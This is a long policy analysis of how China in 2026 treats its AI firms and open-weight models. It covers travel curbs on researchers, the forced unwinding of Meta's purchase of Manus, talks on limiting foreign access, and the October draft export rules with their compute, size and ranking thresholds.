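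Webster thinks hacking could well be the trigger, which partly agrees with Scott Alexander, who expected it to be the first AI skill to frighten governments. A Chinese model as capable as Mythos, the Anthropic model that found long-standing flaws in widely used software, could put important Chinese systems in danger. If criminals used it to cause a disaster abroad, China might face the kind of blame it faced over Covid. But Webster doesn't expect officials to act on a model's test scores alone. China was already vulnerable to American spies and saboteurs, and Anthropic needed skilled staff and enormous computing power as well as a new model to find those flaws. Beijing has to judge whether some group has the skill, the computers and the wish to attack China and lacks only a better model. An engineer at Zhipu made a similar argument to Cheung and Wang, that only the United States has enough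 computing power to threaten China, and it has stronger models anyway.

Both arguments understate the threat from small attackers. DeepSeek V4 Pro could attempt the British testers' simulated break-in for little more than a dollar a run, so an attacker on a small budget can make many attempts, though probably not against the best-defended systems. Ordinary companies and hospitals are more exposed, and it is hard to guess whether enough damage to them would change the leadership's mind.

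The third danger is that someone uses a model to help make a biological or chemical weapon. Webster thinks a laboratory demonstration might be enough to prompt new controls. Officials might not ban open weights, since they could instead require companies to remove dangerous material from the training data or train models to refuse such requests. It is doubtful that this would work well, because anyone who has the weights can often undo a trained refusal. But a forecast depends on whether Chinese officials would be satisfied with it, and Webster thinks they might be.

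His last point explains why officials may feel they can wait. Chinese models trail American ones, so any extraordinary danger should appear in the United States first, and Beijing could then block the next Chinese release. This depends on American companies noticing and disclosing the danger in time, and on the lag being long enough for Beijing to act. Webster uses the common estimate that the lag is about six months, but the shortest measurement when K3.1 Pro came out was 64 days. He adds that even a serious incident might end only the most advanced open releases.

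Chinese legal scholars have been working on ways to do that. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers at a roundtable at the Supreme People's Court in May 2026. Under his scheme, companies would file a notice for ordinary open-source technology, undergo a security assessment and face export controls for advanced technology, and generally not publish core technology that affects national security. By late July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining similar ideas to the public.

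Webster thinks the threat of serious harm from hacking or from biological or chemical weapons might change officials' minds. Arcesati, in the DigiChina collection, suggests that officials who were discussing limits with the companies that July may instead have been worried about China's know-how leaking to competitors. Officials could have that worry without a disaster, and it grows as Chinese models improve. It would also help explain why the ministry in charge of exports was the one that published draft controls in October.

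## Travel limits, the Manus sale and the July 2026 talks on foreign access

Chinese officials were guarding know-how well before the commerce ministry drafted any rule on models, and they began with the people who have it.

### Permission to travel

In early March 2025, about six weeks after R1 came out, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. According to The Decoder, officials feared that travellers might leak sensitive information or that American companies might acquire valuable technology. The authorities did not ban the trips.

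The Information then reported that DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer, had taken the stricter step of holding the passports of key staff, especially in research and development, so that they couldn't leave China without approval. The Verge Today's *DeepSeek engineers have handed in their China passports* attributes the report to three anonymous sources and gives the purpose as preventing leaks of trade secrets "or even state secrets". The Decoder noted that nobody had confirmed whether the order came from DeepSeek's management or the government, or how many of the lab's roughly 130 employees it covered.

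A private firm has its own reasons for keeping engineers in the country. NDTV mentions a fear of desertion as well as leaks, which fits Liang Wenfeng's emphasis on keeping his team together. State-owned companies in China commonly hold their senior executives' passports, so High-Flyer may have copied the practice. The mention of state secrets is weak evidence of official involvement.

Bloomberg's 2026 reporting is clearer about who was responsible. *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent*, its 26 May story as carried by The Edge Singapore, says government agencies had begun requiring some people at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad. Some private-sector engineers already had to report their trips, but not necessarily ask permission. The state had long restricted nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives of state firms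 in this way, but extending the restrictions to private companies was new. Agencies chose founders, researchers and executives by their importance to the country, regardless of rank or employer. Bloomberg's sources were again anonymous and couldn't say how many people the rule covered.

In late September Bloomberg reported that the approval requirement now extended to families. According to Newtalk (2026), a Taiwanese news site that summarised the story, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives needed permission even for short trips. The requirement wasn't a complete ban on travel, and Bloomberg couldn't establish whether it applied to the families of everyone on the list.

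The government has published only part of the legal basis for these measures. On 31 July 2026, Xinhua published the State Council's new rules on leaving and entering China, which took effect on 15 September. Under Article 4, the commerce ministry and other departments can bar citizens from leaving if they have broken rules on export control or technology trade in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. The article sets no time limit for this ban, though it limits two other kinds of exit ban, for offences such as obtaining travel documents by fraud and for crimes abroad, to three years. Article 6 requires officials to give the person written reasons and explain how to appeal, unless doing so might affect national security or a criminal investigation. A case about AI secrets could easily fall under that exception.

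None of this creates the approval system that Bloomberg described. In *841 号令深度解读*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, 宋 and 管 (2026) point out that the rules add no general requirement to get permission before leaving. Exit bans under Article 4 punish a breach, whereas the approvals apply to people who have done nothing wrong and presumably rest on private instructions from officials.

Lawyers and analysts also disagree about how far Article 4 goes. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese centre for export-control information, thinks it allows exit bans wherever officials see a threat to national security, even without a breach of export rules. The clause on technology does mention a breach, so the narrower reading seems better, though officials will decide how to apply the clause. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told the news agency AFP that such terms are vague and that outsiders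 will learn what they mean only from actual cases (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

These limits were the closest parallel to AI 2027 in China's treatment of its AI firms by the summer of 2026. In both cases, the state treats researchers as strategic assets. But the scenario's researchers work for one collective and are due to move to a guarded campus. China's actual researchers still live in ordinary cities and work for competing firms, and nothing in the reports suggests that the state assigns them jobs or pools their work.

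The limits haven't kept their work secret either. DeepSeek kept publishing its models after The Information's story about passports, and its technical reports explain methods that a spy might otherwise have had to steal. The travel rules can protect what the reports leave out, such as failed experiments, plans for the next model and the judgement of the engineers, whom a foreign company might hire. Liang also sees DeepSeek's advantage in its staff, and a government that agreed with him could consistently restrict travel while allowing open release.

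The policy could still weaken the firms it is meant to protect. Bloomberg suggests that it will make recruitment harder and may push ambitious engineers to leave earlier, before officials consider them important. DeepSeek would probably suffer less than firms that rely on researchers returning from abroad, because it has recruited mainly in China.

### Meta's purchase of Manus

An American company can also get Chinese engineers by buying the firm that employs them. Manus makes an AI agent that independently carries out tasks such as market research, coding and data analysis. Its founders started in Wuhan and Beijing, and Chinese state media celebrated the product as the next DeepSeek when it launched in March 2025, according to *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a note from the American law firm O'Melveny.

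That summer the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore. According to a Reuters story on GDN Online, the move let its parent company, Butterfly Effect, get around American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI firms and Chinese rules on sending intellectual property and capital abroad. In December Meta bought Manus for more than $2 billion.

China's commerce ministry said in January 2026 that it would check whether the deal had broken rules on foreign investment, technology transfer or export control. Quartz (2026) reports that Meta replied in March that it had met all legal requirements. That month, China barred two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving the country, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*.

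On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, issued a one-sentence decision. It prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and required everyone involved to withdraw. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) notes that the statement didn't name Meta.

Beijing needed a legal way to undo an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one after the deal had closed. The NDRC acted through the office that reviews foreign investment for national security, under measures that took effect in 2021. O'Melveny explains that export controls and data rules could restrict what Manus sent abroad but gave officials no power to reverse a change of ownership. The competition regulator could have called in the deal, but only after a long review, with evidence of harm to competition and published reasons. The security review gave officials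 wide discretion and let them act quickly without explaining their decision.

*The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) describes how such a review normally works. Foreign investors must notify the government before they take control of a Chinese business in a sensitive field, including important information technology. An investor with less than half the shares can still have control if it can materially influence the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. The review has up to three stages, of 15, 30 and 60 working days, and officials can extend the last. They then clear the deal, clear it with conditions or prohibit it. If they prohibit it, they can order the parties to restore things as they were before the deal.

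The measures cover indirect as well as direct investment in China, which helps explain how officials could apply them to a company in Singapore. The Chinese state broadcaster, CGTN (2026), called Manus Singapore-based but described the transaction as a foreign investment in the Manus "project". O'Melveny thinks officials chose the word "project" to look past the corporate structure to the Chinese business behind it. This was the first time officials had used the measures to unwind a completed deal.

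The NDRC gave no reasons. Zhou, a Beijing lawyer, infers four: technology developed in China, data connected with China, an apparent attempt to escape regulation by moving abroad, and the advantage an American rival would gain. He thinks the last may be the most important. Reuters later reported that investigators were also looking at other start-ups that had moved abroad, which suggests that the move mattered too. Founders now have to assume that moving a company abroad won't free them to sell it.

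The founders' presence in China must have given the government more leverage, because an order from Beijing is harder to enforce in Singapore or California. CISTEC connects the exit ban on Manus's chief executive with the July rules, which it says provide a clear legal basis for such bans. If so, officials imposed the ban before they wrote a clearer legal power to do so.

Separating Meta and Manus took months. Stan (2026), in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, reported that by June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to wind down their use of Manus, while the founders looked for $1 billion to buy the company back. In early September, TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported that the founders were running the company again.

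On 8 October Manus announced that it had raised more than $500 million. Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and existing investors Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund joined. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), a Reuters report with the headline figure in Singapore dollars, adds that Manus had considered a joint venture incorporated in China as a step towards a Hong Kong listing. The listing process won't start before 2027. According to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026), Manus had earlier sought a valuation of $4 billion, about twice what Meta paid, but hasn't disclosed the valuation it got. Peng reports that Manus is reopening its Beijing office.

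Beijing brought part of the business back to China without taking it over. None of the five named investors is a state fund, and Manus is hiring both in China and abroad. The state stopped Manus from joining an American company but then left it to compete, and there is no sign of the merger imagined in AI 2027.

China's treatment of Manus is odd given how it treats open models. Zhou describes Manus's core technology as algorithms, system design and ways of coordinating several models. Officials would not let Meta own that technology, yet Meta's engineers could download and study Qwen or Kimi, which cost far more to train. One explanation is that a buyer gets the team, the customers, the data and whatever the company makes next, which a download doesn't provide. Published weights give everyone, including Chinese firms, one finished product. A state worried about losing its lead in a field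 would object to a sale long before it objected to published weights.

The government was also tightening the rules on Chinese investment abroad. Reed Smith (2026), another law firm, explains that the State Council's new regulations on outbound investment provide for supervision of overseas projects from start to finish, with stricter treatment for some than for others. They took effect on 1 July. The State Council had approved them on 17 April, ten days before the Manus order, but the Manus review, under way since January, could still have influenced them.

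### The talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai

On 8 July 2026, nine days before Xi's speech praising open source, Reuters reported that officials were considering limits on foreign use of China's most advanced models (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Over the previous month, the commerce ministry had led meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and NDRC officials had attended. The ministry and the NDRC jointly run the security review that undid the Manus sale, so they were in a position to act on any decision.

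All three of Reuters' sources for the talks were anonymous, and they didn't all vouch for every detail.

| What Reuters reported | Who said so |
|---|---|
| Officials discussed limits on the most advanced models, both closed and more open ones | two sources |
| They discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law | one source |
| They raised the possibility of restricting who may fund Chinese AI start-ups | the same source |
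| The scope was undecided, and the limits might apply only to future models | two sources |
| Officials were worried that Anthropic's Mythos could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against China | two sources |
| Investigators were checking whether Manus and other start-ups that moved abroad had broken export-control law | two sources and a third person |

Neither the ministries nor the companies answered Reuters' questions. Reuters couldn't establish how the restrictions would work, when they would begin or whether they would take effect. It named only some of the companies present, so it's unclear whether DeepSeek and Moonshot were there.

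The phrase "overseas access" covers two different measures. A company can refuse foreign customers of its API, though this can be hard to enforce. When the American government ordered Anthropic in June to keep foreign nationals away from its most advanced models, the company couldn't verify nationality in real time and switched the models off for everybody. Open-weight models can't be restricted this way, because any Chinese developer who can download the file can post a copy abroad. Limiting foreign access to such a model would therefore mean not publishing it, or giving it only to approved users inside China.

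If officials had adopted that for the best models, China would have come closest to the secrecy of AI 2027, without any merger. The reported worry about Mythos fits Scott Alexander's account, in which China would close its models because it feared hacking, better than Kokotajlo's, in which it would close them because it thought it was winning.

Keeping foreigners from Z.ai's models does nothing to stop Washington from using Mythos against China. Such a limit makes more sense as preparation for a Chinese model of similar power. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security firm 360, has publicly called for such a model, and a government that had one would have obvious reasons to keep it private. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026), says more broadly that China will have to face the fact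 that some models will eventually be dangerous.

Moonshot and Alibaba released open models later that summer, so the talks produced no immediate ban. Those releases are weaker evidence about future models than about current ones, since Reuters had already warned that the limits might apply only to future models. In October the ministry told Xinhua that selling foreigners access through an API or app would fall outside its draft export rules.

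The proposed national security offence was aimed at people more than at models. Publishing a company's own weights isn't a leak or theft, but taking unpublished training code to a foreign employer is, and the proposal would make that a case for the state instead of a dispute between companies. The offence would probably affect openness indirectly, because engineers unsure what counted as proprietary might put less into their technical reports. Outsiders would then learn less from a release even if the weights were still free. Reuters' source didn't say whether the offence would cover leaks between Chinese firms. If it did, it would discourage firms from sharing secrets, and Kokotajlo thought such sharing was the main purpose of nationalization.

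Restricting investors would extend an existing practice. The Information reported in 2025 that the Chinese government was directly involved in deciding who could invest in DeepSeek, and Bloomberg wrote that Beijing moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology firms after the Manus deal. The United States has restricted its own investors since January 2025, under rules that cover some Chinese AI systems. DeepSeek's main backers in 2026 were Chinese, but both governments were discouraging American investment, so their nationality doesn't show whether Beijing picked them. A formal limit would also make Chinese start-ups more dependent on Tencent, Alibaba and state funds, which could in time give the government more say over whether the start-ups publish their models.

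## The October 2026 draft export rules for large AI models

On 16 October 2026, the commerce ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, a set of draft rules that proposes export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the core technology of the largest models. The commerce ministry had also led the July talks on foreign access. That month, *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) described Beijing as weighing controls on model weights, training data and chip designs, and the October draft includes all three.

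Under the draft, a company would need a licence to publish the weights of a very large model for the first time. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) says it will grant these licences automatically, but the state would gain a regular legal occasion to refuse, which it hasn't had before. The draft stops short of the closure that some investors and foreign analysts took the announcement to mean.

### A draft catalogue and a duty already in force

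China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export (prohibited) or may export only with a licence (restricted), and has revised it several times since 2001. The official draft (商务部 [MOFCOM], 2026) proposes 40 additions: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The AI items cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public could comment on the scope, thresholds and exemptions from 16 October to 15 November. None of the additions takes effect until the ministries adopt a revised catalogue.

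The announcement also requires companies to register on a MOFCOM website before exporting any technology on the draft list. This duty took effect immediately, on 16 October, and covers exports that were already under way. It applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad or licenses it from China for use abroad, and when the technology's owner or controller becomes a foreign entity. MOFCOM can add other situations by notice. To register, a company must name the recipient, destination, technology, intended use and expected value of the deal.

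MOFCOM told reporters, in answers 凤凰网 published in full, that it wanted to learn the demand for such exports and guard against risks. Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The announcement sets no waiting period and no grounds for refusing a registration, so on paper a company only has to notify the ministry. The duty to register ends when the revised catalogue takes effect and licences replace registration.

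The condition about foreign owners closely matches Meta's purchase of Manus. According to 荣 (2026), *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the magazine South Reviews, that case gave the new controls an important push. The Fudan Development Institute, a Shanghai think tank, had criticised Manus for going abroad "by way of a bath", meaning that the company shed its Chinese origin in Singapore before selling itself to an American buyer. Officials had to undo that sale after it closed, whereas the registration duty requires the owners of a listed technology to report such a deal beforehand. Manus's move to Singapore might also have needed registration if it transferred technology developed in China to a foreign company.

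### How a model becomes restricted

The thresholds are in an annex to the announcement, which 荣 goes through. The core technology of a large model becomes restricted if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- training took at least 10^26 FLOP
- the model has at least two trillion parameters
- its ability ranks in the world's top ten.

The compute threshold is five times what AI 2027 estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4 and a tenth of what the scenario's leading American company uses in late 2025.

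"Core technology" appears to include model weights as well as training methods, because MOFCOM treats installing a restricted model on servers abroad as an export, and that mainly involves sending the weights across the border.

A developer can find the first two numbers in its own records. The ranking is much harder to apply, although 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary by an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, presents all three as clear figures that spare companies from guessing. Estimates of a Chinese model's capability can differ by months depending on the test, as they did for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Someone would also have to decide whether several versions of one company's model each take a place in the ranking, and whether unreleased models count.

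The ranking makes the rule harder to avoid. A company could stay under the size threshold by training a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, but that model would probably still rank in the top ten. The ranking also updates automatically, since a model drops out when ten better ones exist. The other two figures are fixed until officials change them, and models that are unusual today may be ordinary in two years. MOFCOM has promised to remove outdated technologies from the list.

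A model can also become restricted because of its training data. Chinese data law has a category of "core data", which bears most directly on national security and the economy, and a broader category of "important data". The draft would restrict large models that provide services after training on important data, and 玉渊谭天 explains that this applies to models of any size. So a company that fine-tuned a small Qwen model on sensitive power grid records might need a licence to send it abroad, even though anyone can download the original for free.

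Agents have thresholds of their own, and 荣 lists three ways for an agent's technology to become restricted:

| Skill | Threshold for restriction |
|---|---|
| Planning | splits a task into 20 or more steps, with 80% accuracy in the splitting and 90% success on the steps |
| Working in a team | 60 or more agents at once, taking at most twice as long as one agent, with 85% consistency |
| Using tools | chooses among 200 or more outside tools with 90% accuracy, and succeeds 90% of the time when combining three or more |

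These thresholds are precise, but whether a model meets them will depend heavily on the tasks used to test it. Almost any good agent can plan 20 steps of an easy job with 90% success, while even the best agents fail at hard jobs.

### What the draft would prohibit

The draft would prohibit the export of large models that have been trained on core data and provide services. It would also prohibit the export of high-performance agents built specifically or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. Companies could not get a licence to export these prohibited technologies. An agent with the same abilities but a civilian purpose would only be restricted.

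The third prohibition relevant to AI models covers AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code, meaning attack software that rewrites itself to escape detection. MOFCOM argued that such technology could be used against critical systems and could endanger China and other countries if "non-state actors" got hold of it. AI-assisted discovery of software flaws would be restricted rather than prohibited, presumably because defenders need it as much as attackers do.

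Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes the researcher Zhao Qiuyan as saying that "core large models" are in the prohibited category and "important large models" in the restricted one. "Core" and "important" describe the training data, as both 荣 and 玉渊谭天 make clear. A model's rank or size alone can only make it restricted, so the quote does not mean that China plans to ban the export of its best models, though it could easily be read that way.

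### What counts as an export

MOFCOM's answers depend on whether restricted technology leaves China. A foreigner who uses a Chinese chatbot never receives the weights. AsiaOne's first report, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), also distinguished deploying a model overseas from giving people access to it.

| What a Chinese company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
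|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app, website or online software | not an export of the model |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | not an export of the model |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | export, with an automatic licence |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | export, with an ordinary licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | export, with an automatic licence |
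| Shares technology that is already public | outside the rules |

The exemption for devices is a little odd, since a model on a phone in Jakarta has still left China. Officials may have reasoned that a version small enough to run on a phone has lost most of what made the original worth controlling.

Chinese companies would also get automatic licences when they use data centres that they build and run abroad, have chips made abroad, do joint research with foreign resources, or help set international standards. So far, MOFCOM has promised only "more convenience and support" for exports needed for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July. In time, this could let officials approve a closed model for a member's government servers and refuse it to others.

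### Three models put through the tests

The draft rules would restrict Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro for its size alone, because it has nearly three trillion parameters. They would almost certainly restrict it for its rank too, because its predecessor, K3, ranked fourth in the world on one widely used index.

Whether it meets the compute test is less clear. A common rule of thumb is that training on text takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters used per token and D is the number of training tokens. K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so it would need about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP. If it used all of its 2.8 trillion parameters for every token, about 6 trillion tokens would be enough. The reinforcement learning that Moonshot added for K3.1 Pro also counts, and outsiders can't easily estimate it. A model built like K3 can therefore far exceed the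 size limit and still be near or below the compute limit.

DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, a fifth below the limit. 荣 nevertheless counts it as restricted in principle because it ranked in the global top ten in October. It may well have dropped out since, given how many strong models came out that autumn. Its status makes little practical difference, because DeepSeek published the full weights in April under the MIT licence, and the draft excludes technology that is already public.

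The small Qwen model is the easiest case. Suppose Alibaba publishes a new one with 32 billion parameters, which is 1.6% of the size limit. By the same rule of thumb, Alibaba would have to train it on about 520 trillion tokens of text to reach the compute limit, far more than developers use for a model of that size. It wouldn't be in the world's top ten either. Alibaba could upload it without registering or asking permission, as long as it hadn't trained the model on sensitive data or built it for one of the controlled uses. Most Qwen downloads are of models like this, so the draft would hardly affect how most people use Chinese AI.

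### Whether a first upload is an export

The announcement excludes technology that has "already" become public through open source or academic papers. This covers Kimi K3 and the published version of Qwen3.8-Max, although both have over two trillion parameters. A new model is not public until its maker uploads it, so the exclusion may not cover the upload. One could argue that uploading a model puts it in the public domain and leaves nothing to license, in which case the rules would not apply to open releases at all.

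MOFCOM's answers suggest that publishing a model's weights counts as an export, since the ministry listed "open-sourcing" AI technology among the exports that qualify for automatic licences. The business outlet Caixin (财新) came to the same conclusion in *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), reporting that models already open-sourced are outside the rules and that future open releases can get automatic licences. The registration duty also supports this reading, because publishing weights under the MIT licence gives anyone in the world permission to use them, which fits the description of licensing Chinese technology for use abroad.

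So the first upload of a restricted model counts as an export, but not what other people do with the file afterwards. A new version would presumably count as another export. This could apply to the version of Qwen3.8-Max that handles images and video, since Alibaba has published only a text version so far.

Under this reading, the draft treats closed models more strictly than open ones. 荣 notes that Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which has more than two trillion parameters, doesn't qualify for the exclusion because Baidu never published it. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, launched in November, is in the same position. Alibaba can sell access to it worldwide, but to install it on the servers of a bank in Singapore it would need an ordinary licence, which officials could refuse. If Alibaba published the weights, the bank could download them. This difference is consistent with encouraging open source, which MOFCOM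 named as one of its two main aims for the AI items. So the draft gives Alibaba no reason to keep Qwen4-Max closed, unless the company doubts that the automatic licences will be automatic in practice.

This reading raises two practical doubts. First, exporters must register a recipient, a destination and an expected value, which suits a contract with one customer much better than a file anyone can download for free. Second, MOFCOM doesn't define open source in its answers. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting companies to sign separate agreements with Moonshot, so K3 isn't open source by a strict definition. 荣 still treats it as public, but a stricter official could decide that such releases don't qualify for an automatic licence.

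### Releases since 16 October

The clearest evidence of how officials apply the duty is a 22 October report by 玉渊谭天, an account close to the government, that DeepSeek and MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, had registered and then completed their open releases and overseas licensing. The report didn't name the models. The duty was six days old, so registration evidently takes less than a week, at least for prominent companies when officials want to reassure people. The account was trying to calm fears about the draft, so it had reason to pick cases that went smoothly.

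*China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that DeepSeek didn't need this approval to operate abroad, because foreigners were already using its models. The registrations matter mainly because they confirm that officials expect developers to report open releases in advance. They can't show whether officials will always grant licences, because no licence requirement is in force yet.

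Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. This is a harder test because the draft would plainly restrict that model. Moonshot should have registered first, but 玉渊谭天's report came out the day before the company announced the model, so it couldn't have mentioned it. It is unclear what happened in private, but the release went ahead.

Another release raises a problem with the hacking items. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available for download by 22 October, while the ministries were proposing to ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious code. The ban was probably written with dedicated attack tools in mind, but strong general models such as K3.1 Pro can also write attack code.

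If officials decided that such a model contains the prohibited technology, the promised automatic licences wouldn't help, because nobody can license a prohibited export. Moonshot's release suggests that officials don't interpret the item so broadly, or that they haven't had to decide. Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training, which a company worried about this ban would have had good reason to do, but there is no evidence that the draft was its reason. Moonshot had to train the model before the draft came out, so the draft could have influenced it only if the company knew of the proposal early. That is possible, because 玉渊谭天 reports that officials began work on the draft in the first half of the year and consulted leading companies, but it doesn't say which ones.

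### Whether the rules would end open release

Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), thinks Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models, though it isn't doing so now. She also thinks a cut-off could hurt foreign start-ups and research institutions even more than the Chinese AI industry, because they have come to depend on the models. Her reading fits the official documents better than either the alarmed or the reassuring ones do. MOFCOM promises that exports will "basically" go out as soon as companies report them, which already leaves some room for exceptions.

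The state could already have stopped a release before October. In August, Webster thought the balance was undecided, and the draft partly settles it in favour of openness for now. The draft would also give officials a routine they have lacked, in which they learn about each top model before its public release and approve or hold back an application. They could then quietly end open release of the best models by removing open-sourcing from the list of automatic licences or by letting applications wait.

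The draft would require a licence just before a model's weights are first uploaded, the last point at which a government can keep them from spreading. That timing is sensible if one wants a control at all. Two weeks before the draft appeared, Khawam (2026) argued in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can reduce the risks of open weights only at certain chokepoints. Beijing can control release at this point more easily than Washington can, because the companies making the strongest open models are in China.

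The lawyers whose views are public took part in preparing the draft, so they aren't independent critics. Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, of the Beijing firm Dacheng, told 玉渊谭天 that officials had adjusted some of the AI items over several months to follow developments in the industry, and had adopted many of the companies' suggestions. They now want clearer instructions on how to comply. Liu Hongmei thinks companies' overseas plans can go ahead much as before, since they can apply for a licence for anything restricted. Her point applies to restricted technology in general, but a company planning a launch also needs to know how long a licence takes.

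玉渊谭天 also defended open weights on safety grounds, which is unusual for official commentary. It argued that training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips but testing one takes far fewer, so if the weights are public, many more research institutes and governments can look for dangers and build protective tools. This is true, but nobody can recall a published model after finding a danger in it, and the draft's ban on malicious-code technology suggests that officials know this.

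Chinese academics defended the draft mainly as ordinary economic policy. Cui Fan, of the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States, the European Union and Japan all control technology exports, and that the catalogue stops others from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced work. His argument applies well to the solar technologies, where Chinese firms lead, but less well to open models, because their developers already let anyone download the weights.

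Each of the two explanations for how China might close its models has some support in the draft. MOFCOM's worry about criminals getting malware fits Scott Alexander's account. The top-ten test, which would make officials pay attention as Chinese models approach the frontier, fits Daniel Kokotajlo's. But the announcement includes no call for companies to share researchers, weights or computers, so even under a strict version the firms would still compete with one another and would need permission to publish.

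On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed. The comment period closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December, so companies only have to comply with the registration duty. The most important question for open models is whether the final version keeps the automatic licence for open-sourcing. Without it, Moonshot would need case-by-case approval from officials to publish another model the size of K3.1 Pro, while Alibaba could keep releasing its small Qwen models.

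## Whether China's AI firms are being merged into one national project

The October draft would require China's AI companies to ask permission before publishing their largest models, but the companies would remain separate. In AI 2027, the companies' researchers join DeepCent's collective in stages.

A government can bring an industry together to different degrees. It can buy shares in firms that continue to compete, require them to share research, pool their computers and decide who uses them, or put everyone under one leader. By early December 2026, the Chinese state had bought many shares in AI firms and was building a national network for renting out computing power. No published rule required firms to share research, and there were no reports of one leading laboratory absorbing another.

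### State shareholders

Government-linked investors took part in fewer than ten Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025, according to figures from the data firm PitchBook reported by Lazarus (2026) in *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*. Chen (2026), in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, describes layers of national funds, local investment vehicles, state-owned companies and privately managed funds. The National AI Industry Investment Fund started with 60 billion yuan, according to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*. It put one billion yuan into each of DeepSeek's two funding rounds, and the two investments total about 3% of its starting money.

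Press reports have sometimes treated deals still under negotiation as done. In May 2026 The Next Web's *China’s Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round* described DeepSeek as moving "from self-funded outlier to state-backed national champion", because the state's main chip investment fund was in talks to lead its first funding round. State investors supplied only 2% of that round, though much more of the next.

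Moonshot's new shareholders in the spring included a Beijing AI fund, a fund under the Shanghai state investor Guosheng, and the state telecoms company China Mobile. Cheng (2026), in *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups*, took this as a sign that a "national team" was consolidating around a few firms. But the venture arm of Meituan, a private food-delivery company, led the funding round.

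China Mobile is probably the most interesting of these investors. It also bought into DeepSeek in October, and Yicai reported in November that China Mobile had signed a cooperation agreement with Zhipu (Z.ai). Cheng quotes a researcher, Wang Peng, who says state investors increasingly bring computing power and data as well as money. A small shareholder that owns data centres might therefore have more influence over a lab short of chips than a large shareholder that can offer only money.

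Private companies also hold overlapping stakes. Tencent owns part of both DeepSeek and Moonshot, and Alibaba has backed Moonshot and MiniMax while building its own Qwen models. Despite these ties, the laboratories have so far kept competing. The size of a stake is a poor guide to control. In 2021 a state-linked fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got a seat on its board.

### Two listings and some newcomers

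Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua University, and MiniMax raised money by selling shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| | Zhipu (Z.ai) | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | 8 January 2026 | 9 January 2026 |
| Market value soon afterwards | about $9 billion | about $14 billion |
| Revenue | 191 million yuan (first half of 2025) | 539 million yuan (all of 2025) |
| Net loss | 2.36 billion yuan (first half of 2025) | 12.76 billion yuan (all of 2025) |

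The market values come from Xu's *MiniMax and Zhipu’s stellar Hong Kong IPOs supercharge China’s AI ambitions*. Most of MiniMax's loss was an accounting charge. Without it, the loss was 1.92 billion yuan, still more than three times revenue, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026).

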